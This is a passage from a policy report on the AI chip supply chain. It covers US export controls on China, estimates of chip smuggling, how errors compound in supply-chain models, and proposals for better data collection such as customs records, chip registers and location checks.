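The rule will probably restrict training more than inference. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones that share a workload. A company could stay below it by renting 150 B300s from each of ten unconnected providers. Those chips would be enough to answer users' questions but poorly suited to training a large model, which needs all its chips connected. The rule also appears not to cover data centres inside the United States, because no export takes place there.

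### The rules in early December 2026

| Link | American policy towards China |
|---|---|
| EUV machines | No sales |
| DUV machines | Partial controls; the MATCH Act is a proposal |
| HBM | Restricted since December 2024 |
| H200s and slower advanced chips | Case-by-case licences, with a limit on volume |
| Faster chips | Applications presumed to be refused |
| Rented chips abroad | Licence needed above 12 million units of performance |

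The November rule is an interim final rule, meaning that it already applies but the government may still change it. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS would normally have written the rule, but it says the Treasury and the National Security Council did. BIS reviews licence applications under the new rule case by case, so the rule's effect also depends on how many applications BIS approves.

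### Do controls protect a lead or speed up Chinese production?

The case for controls is that they limit the number and quality of China's chips. McGuire argues that Huawei's small output shows the controls are working. The controls also seem to hold back investment. McGuire reports that American cloud companies spend seven times as much on AI data centres as Chinese ones, and attributes this mainly to China's lack of chips. DeepSeek has repeatedly said that computing power is its biggest constraint.

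Critics reply that controls encourage China to build its own industry. Epoch AI describes one way this could happen. Chinese labs that can't get Nvidia chips use Huawei's Ascend chips, find faults in the software and help to fix them, which makes the next lab more willing to switch. IFP thinks American sales would do little to prevent this, because Huawei can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand and so would sell all of them anyway. It also expects the Chinese government to protect its chipmakers whatever the United States does.

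The models can at least show how much the controls would have to raise Chinese production to make up for the lost imports. Suppose the controls deny China 3 million H200s a year, or 3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using Chinese HBM. Even if Huawei made all of them only because of the controls, China would still have less computing power that year than if it had bought the H200s.

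By 2030, controls could instead be increasing China's computing power. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. If controls were responsible for more than 17% to 25% of that output, China would have more computing power that year than with the H200s and no controls. The threshold would be higher if American sales had grown by then. No model can show how much of China's investment is a response to controls, because China was already trying to become self-sufficient. Controls therefore very probably reduce China's computing power through 2028, but their effect after that is much less certain.

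These models don't test whether more computing power leads to better AI. According to IFP, more computing power allows larger training runs, more experiments, more competing labs and more users served. But CSIS argued that a larger national total may not be decisive.

### Lost sales and retaliation

Before the controls, China accounted for 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue, according to McGuire. At $25,000 each, 3 million H200s would bring in $75 billion. But a ban costs Nvidia that much only if it has spare capacity. When memory is scarce and other customers want more chips than Nvidia can make, it can sell those chips elsewhere and loses little.

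How much American users would lose if Nvidia sold to China also depends on whether supply can expand. Critics of the controls who count the full $75 billion as lost sales assume that it can, while supporters who warn that exports would take chips from American companies assume that it can't. HBM was almost sold out in late 2025, which favours the supporters' assumption for now. If memory makers catch up with demand, lost sales will become a stronger objection to the controls. Equipment makers may lose more, because a machine that ASML doesn't sell to a Chinese factory may have no other buyer.

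Retaliation is the hardest consequence of export controls to model. China has already used its control of minerals against other countries. An analyst can estimate the damage from a given cutoff if stocks and alternative suppliers are known, but whether Beijing would order one in response to the MATCH Act or the November rule is a political judgement. In the official text of the November rule, the United States also warns other governments that they could face import restrictions or tighter limits on their own supply of chips if they tolerate evasion. That threat gives Malaysia or Singapore a reason to enforce the rule, but also a reason to look for suppliers outside American control.

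## What data are missing, and how wrong could the models be?

Most of the numbers in models of the AI supply chain are estimates, because the companies that know the true figures rarely publish them. The table sorts the main facts by how an outsider could learn them.

| Link | Disclosed | Inferred | Sold to paying customers | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | TSMC's revenue from each process | Wafer prices, numbers of wafers, typical yields | Foundry capacity by region | The yield of a particular chip |
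| Packaging | General statements that capacity is sold out | TSMC's monthly capacity | Chip shipments, which imply packaging use | How much capacity stands idle |
| Memory | Some HBM revenue | Market size, price per gigabyte | HBM forecasts | What remains of China's stockpile |
| AI chips | Nvidia's AI revenue, occasional unit totals | Average prices, units of each model | Shipment forecasts | Prices in individual contracts |
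| Ownership | Large companies' capital spending | Hyperscalers' chips | Chips by buyer | Most small cloud companies' chips |
| Use | OpenAI's total power | The AI labs' share of Google's and Meta's chips | The split between training and inference | The true split at most labs |
| Location | Some permits and announcements | Capacity of large sites | Site-by-site data | Smuggled chips, many small sites |

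Commercial figures are also mostly estimates. SemiAnalysis lists policymakers among the intended buyers of its Tokenomics Model, an Excel workbook with a year of quarterly updates. An ordinary subscription to its newsletter doesn't include the model. TechInsights' *Geographical AI Compute Power* (2026) covers foundry capacity and export policy by region, but some of the analysis may require a paid subscription. Readers of a policy paper based on these products can't check its numbers.

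### Factories and chips

Epoch AI has to estimate both yields and TSMC's packaging capacity. It considers yields of 50% to 85% typical for dies made with advanced processes, and a wafer at the top of that range gives 1.7 times as many working dies as one at the bottom.

Chip prices are uncertain by a similar factor. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that Google pays about $12,000 for its seventh-generation TPU. Other estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000. Dividing Google's spending by the lowest price instead of the highest gives 1.6 times as many chips.

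Nvidia reports the value of its inventory but not which chips it holds. Reuters reported that the inventory included about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that AI chips make up between 15% and 70% of AMD's inventory. It doesn't model inventories of Google's and Amazon's chips, which probably makes its estimate of their memory use too low.

Estimates of Chinese production differ even more. For Huawei's 2025 output, You et al. found figures of 200,000 chips from the US Commerce Department, 700,000 from Bernstein and 805,000 from SemiAnalysis. They suggest that the department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, without TSMC dies or Korean memory. If so, the low and high figures could both be right.

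### Owners and users

Epoch AI puts a significant minority of the world's AI chips in a category called "Other", which includes chips owned by dozens of small AI cloud companies. The largest, CoreWeave, probably owned more computing capacity than xAI at the end of 2025. The category also includes some "sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United States support. These projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Companies seem to own most of them, so adding them to the cloud companies' chips would count some chips twice.

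Even when a buyer is publicly named, its owners may not be. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reports that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California have Chinese ownership. A count of chips by buyers' headquarters would assign these companies' chips to the United States.

Google and Meta don't say how many chips their AI labs use. Google says its cloud business gets about half of its capacity, but doesn't say whether "half" refers to power, money or computing speed. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used between 32% and 67% of Google's AI capacity, and that Meta's lab used between 33% and 80% of Meta's. It calls the Meta range "pretty rough".

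The split of computing between training and inference is known only roughly, and only for some labs. OpenAI spent about $8 billion, half of its computing budget, on research and development, including training, in 2025. Anthropic spent more than half of its computing budget on research and training. Epoch AI gives no comparable figures for Google or Meta, so analysts have to guess how many of those companies' chips are used to answer users' requests.

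### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. China had about 1.16 million more from legal imports and its own factories, so smuggled chips could make up between a fifth and nearly three-fifths of its total.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of chip smuggling. One starts from indictments and news reports alleging that smugglers diverted about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. Epoch AI reduces this number to allow for false allegations and failed shipments, then divides by the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists discover. It puts that share at 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, based partly on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators and journalists had found 200,000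 smuggled H100-equivalents, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 2 million at 10%.

The other estimate multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers with typical sales of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for chips that users import without a middleman. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years, compared with 530,000 for the estimate based on allegations.

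The two results are close, but both ranges are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap. Other public estimates are not much of a check either, because they are not independent. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 started from an earlier one by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Epoch AI's estimate of grey-market sales also follows the CNAS method. Epoch AI counts 23% more smuggled chips than ChinaTalk but 47% more computing power, because it assumes that more of the chips were Blackwells.

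Two cases account for 89% of the computing power in the allegations, so new facts about either could change the estimate considerably. One involves the server maker Supermicro, and the other Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia looked for those chips in late 2025 and found about 86,000. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses. However, two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia is right, the computing power in the allegations falls by 39%.

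Other evidence suggests that the list is too short. Grunewald cites a report that a single intermediary helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, which is more than Epoch AI's whole list, though the two may overlap. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studied six months of government records, says its findings almost certainly understate the volume because it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the available documents and trade data.

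Customs records are another source of evidence on smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Selling the banned chips is legal in China, so importers there have less reason to hide them than exporters in Malaysia. At the same value per chip as in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 100,000 chips, or 180,000 H100-equivalents. But customs offices can classify goods or record their origin differently, which could explain part of the gap.

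### How errors add up

Suppose an analyst estimates how many chips a lab uses for inference by multiplying five numbers: wafers made, working chips per wafer, the share of chips the lab's parent company bought, the lab's share of those, and the fraction the lab uses for inference. Each number could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5.

If the five errors are independent, some will usually cancel out. The combined uncertainty is then:

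combined factor = exp(√n × ln f)

Here n is the number of inputs and f is the uncertainty factor for each. For five inputs, each uncertain by a factor of 1.5, √5 × ln 1.5 is about 0.91, which gives a combined factor of 2.5. An estimate of 1 million chips would then range from 400,000 to 2.5 million. But if all five errors go in the same direction, the combined factor is 1.5⁵, or 7.6, and the range becomes 130,000 to 7.6 million.

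Errors can also be partly correlated. If every pair has correlation ρ, the analyst replaces √n with √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)).

| Correlation between errors | Combined factor | Range around 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 400,000–2.5 million |
| 0.25 | 3.6 | 280,000–3.6 million |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 210,000–4.8 million |
| 1 | 7.6 | 130,000–7.6 million |

Public models rely on the same few analysts, so there is a real danger that their errors are related. Epoch AI says that its ownership estimates rely significantly on public industry research, and warns readers not to treat them as a substitute for research that isn't public. SemiAnalysis alone supplies evidence on GPU prices, Chinese memory production, the memory that Samsung rushed to China, how Meta divides its chips, and inference speed. If SemiAnalysis is too optimistic about the industry's growth, several of these inputs could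 be too high at once.

Other research firms are also hard to avoid. Counterpoint Research's market shares determine Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of the HBM market, and Akimitsu uses Counterpoint's figures to measure how concentrated that market is. If Counterpoint's shares are wrong, both sets of results will be wrong, even though they look independent.

Epoch AI's models mostly treat uncertain inputs as independent, which Epoch AI acknowledges is a simplification for Google's Nvidia chips and TPUs. An error in the estimate of Google's total spending would push the estimates for both types of chip in the same direction, while an error in the estimated split would push them in opposite directions.

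Shared errors affect comparisons between companies less than they affect the individual estimates. If Nvidia sold fewer chips than Epoch AI thinks, the estimates for Microsoft and Meta are both too high, but their ranking may still be correct. Even a very uncertain input can have little effect on an estimate. Amazon's Trainium2 might make up 20% to 80% of Anthropic's capacity, but Epoch AI found that moving from one end of that range to the other lowers its estimate of Anthropic's computing power by only 15%.

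### Some ranges come from assumptions

Epoch AI's estimate of how many tokens the world's Blackwell chips can produce varies fortyfold, from 500 million to 20 billion a second, depending only on the length of the requests. Even a perfect count of the chips wouldn't narrow that range, because the missing data are about the mix of requests.

Suppose 90% of requests are the short kind and 10% the long kind, each with an answer of 1,000 tokens. Producing a billion output tokens then takes all the chips together:

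0.9 × (1 ÷ 20) + 0.1 × (1 ÷ 0.5) = 0.245 seconds

That is about 4.1 billion tokens a second. The long requests are a tenth of the total but take up 82% of the chips' time. If their share doubles to 20%, output falls to 2.3 billion tokens a second, a bigger change than a 1.5-fold error in the number of chips would cause.

An analyst should therefore give separate results for different request lengths instead of presenting 500 million to 20 billion tokens as a margin of error. A 90% range is one that the analyst thinks probably contains the true value, but these two figures are estimates for different request lengths.

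### How analysts check their models

The most common way to check a result is to compare it with someone else's, but this works only if the other number wasn't used to produce the result. Epoch AI's count of Hopper chips matches Nvidia's, but Nvidia's figure influenced the count. Epoch AI had corrected a programming error that made its GPU prices for 2024 and 2025 higher than intended. The correction pushed its count above Nvidia's figure, so it raised its price assumptions and ended up with almost the same total as before.

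Another check is to compare supply with use. For example, if cloud customers used half of Google's AI capacity in 2025, and DeepMind used 40% for training, as SemiAnalysis estimated, only 10% was left for advertising, search, Google's consumer chatbot and everything else. Epoch AI points out that the two figures conflict. At least one is probably wrong, or they measure capacity differently.

The same method can test claims about where chips are. A Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of the servers in the Supermicro case. Grunewald notes that those servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. So it is hard to believe that they all stayed there.

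Authors can also label how well they know each number. Akimitsu uses four labels: "measured" for official counts, "derived" for calculations from measured numbers, "modeled" for documented estimates, and "proxy" for substitutes, such as cloud revenue in place of the number of chips in the cloud. The labels make weak numbers easy to spot but don't show how large the error could be. Numerical ranges show this, but the people who choose them can be overconfident.

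### Two predictions against the outcome

Amazon's Trainium2 chip allows a fair test of past estimates. In early 2025, Morgan Stanley used packaging allocations to forecast that Amazon would get 1.1 million of the chips that year, or 1.4 million if it also used the wafers meant for the next model. In January 2026, You et al. wrote that this looked like an underestimate. They put the 2025 number at about 2 million and total production since 2024 at 2 to 3 million.

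Amazon then disclosed a total of 1.4 million, which was outside that range. Epoch AI's revised figures for the four quarters of 2025 add up to 1.085 million, so Morgan Stanley's main forecast was off by about 1%. The bank may have been lucky, but its forecast started from a part that every Trainium2 needs.

You and colleagues based their estimate of the total number of Trainium2s on two large data centres built for Anthropic. They estimated that these held 1.3 million chips, about half of the total. Later estimates from Epoch AI imply that the sites held about 1 million, over 70% of Amazon's total. The chip count was therefore too high by a factor of 1.3, and the assumed share was too low by a factor of almost 1.4. Together, these errors made the estimated total too high by a factor of 1.8.

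In March 2026, IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* estimated that the new American export rule could permit sales of up to one million H200 chips to China. Grunewald estimated that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November. IFP had calculated what the rule would allow, not what China would buy, but anyone who used the legal limit as a sales forecast would so far be wrong by a factor of 25, compared with 7.6 from five related errors. The models are least reliable about decisions by governments and buyers, which better counts of factories and chips wouldn't predict.

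### What better data would reveal, and what they would cost

Customs data are the cheapest place to start because governments already collect them, and they can quickly show that trade has changed. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. But these totals can't show whether the computers stayed in Malaysia. A separate customs category for AI servers, with the model and number of chips, would make the records much more useful but add some paperwork. Matching each import with the corresponding export would help most, though governments would have to share records that reveal who is buying from whom.

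Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had also asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). This would leave Malaysia with much of the work of enforcing a US rule.

Official surveys could fill gaps that customs records can't, such as yields, chip prices, stockpiles and the split between training and inference. A statistics agency would collect confidential answers and publish only totals, but even a total can reveal a company's figures when there are few suppliers. TSMC does about 90% of advanced packaging, so a figure for world capacity would nearly reveal TSMC's. There are only three large HBM suppliers, so any two that shared their figures could use the total to work out the third's output. The agency might have to publish ranges or wait a year, by which time the numbers would be out of date. Still, a single disclosure from Amazon removed an error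 of about 1.1 million chips, so even a few delayed totals would be worth having.

Compulsory reporting by data centres would provide the best information on where chips are and how they are used. Each site above a certain size could report its chips, their owner and its largest customers. Reporting should be a small expense for a site that costs billions of dollars, because the operator already needs most of the information to run the site and bill customers. The burden would be greater for small operators, but exempting them would give companies a reason to split large projects into small ones. Operators also may not know whether a customer is training a model or running one, and customers would object to telling them.

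ChinaTalk argues that the American government needs a "Know Your Customer" scheme to enforce its existing rules and learn how companies get around them. Under such a scheme, cloud companies would identify who rents their chips. The November 2026 rule requires some of this identification for Chinese users abroad. A wider scheme would create a sensitive database. Spies could use it to learn which labs are expanding, and attackers could use it to find the sites whose loss would do the most damage. Keeping each country's records separate and publishing only totals would reduce this risk but not remove it.

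A chip register would record who owns each chip and where it is, and owners would report every sale or move. The register could be fairly small if it listed racks instead of individual chips. Epoch AI's figure of 3.4 million Blackwell chips is equivalent to about 47,000 racks of 72 chips each. However, a smuggler could remove chips from a registered rack, so inspectors would have to open some of the racks.

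Location checks could make some of these visits unnecessary. A trusted computer sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 2 milliseconds can't be more than 200 kilometres away. A computer in Singapore could use this method to confirm that a chip was still in a nearby data centre in Malaysia. If the chip had been moved to Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometres away, the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds.

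The chip needs a secret key that nobody can copy, or another machine could reply in its place. A slow reply proves little, since networks can cause delays, and a chip can't reply if its owner has disconnected it. The check also can't identify who is using the chip. Buyers may worry that attackers could exploit the feature, or that the United States could later use it to shut their chips down. Some might choose Chinese chips instead.

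Reporting and registers work best when companies are honest. A firm that hides its real owners could file false papers, so governments would need to check its reports against customs records, electricity use and occasional inspections. They should start with companies that order far more chips than their business seems to need. Grunewald says most of the alleged smuggling cases involved such orders.

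Governments could also pool their data in a shared model. South Korea knows more about memory chips, the Netherlands about lithography, Taiwan about foundries, and the United States about chip design and cloud computing. A joint team could use confidential figures from all four and depend less on commercial analysts. But each government might fear that the others would use its data against its own companies, especially when they disagree about export controls. Outsiders also couldn't fully check a model built on secret data. ChinaTalk hopes that the American government already has a credible secret estimate of China's computing power, but that wouldn't help a parliament or foreign ministry that can't see it.

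If the governments bought the same commercial model, they would get more detail but still share the same errors. It would be better for two teams to work separately, one from factory output and the other from data centres, and publish their methods and ranges each year. For Trainium2, comparing the two teams' estimates would have exposed the disagreement between 1.1 million and 2 million chips before Amazon settled it.
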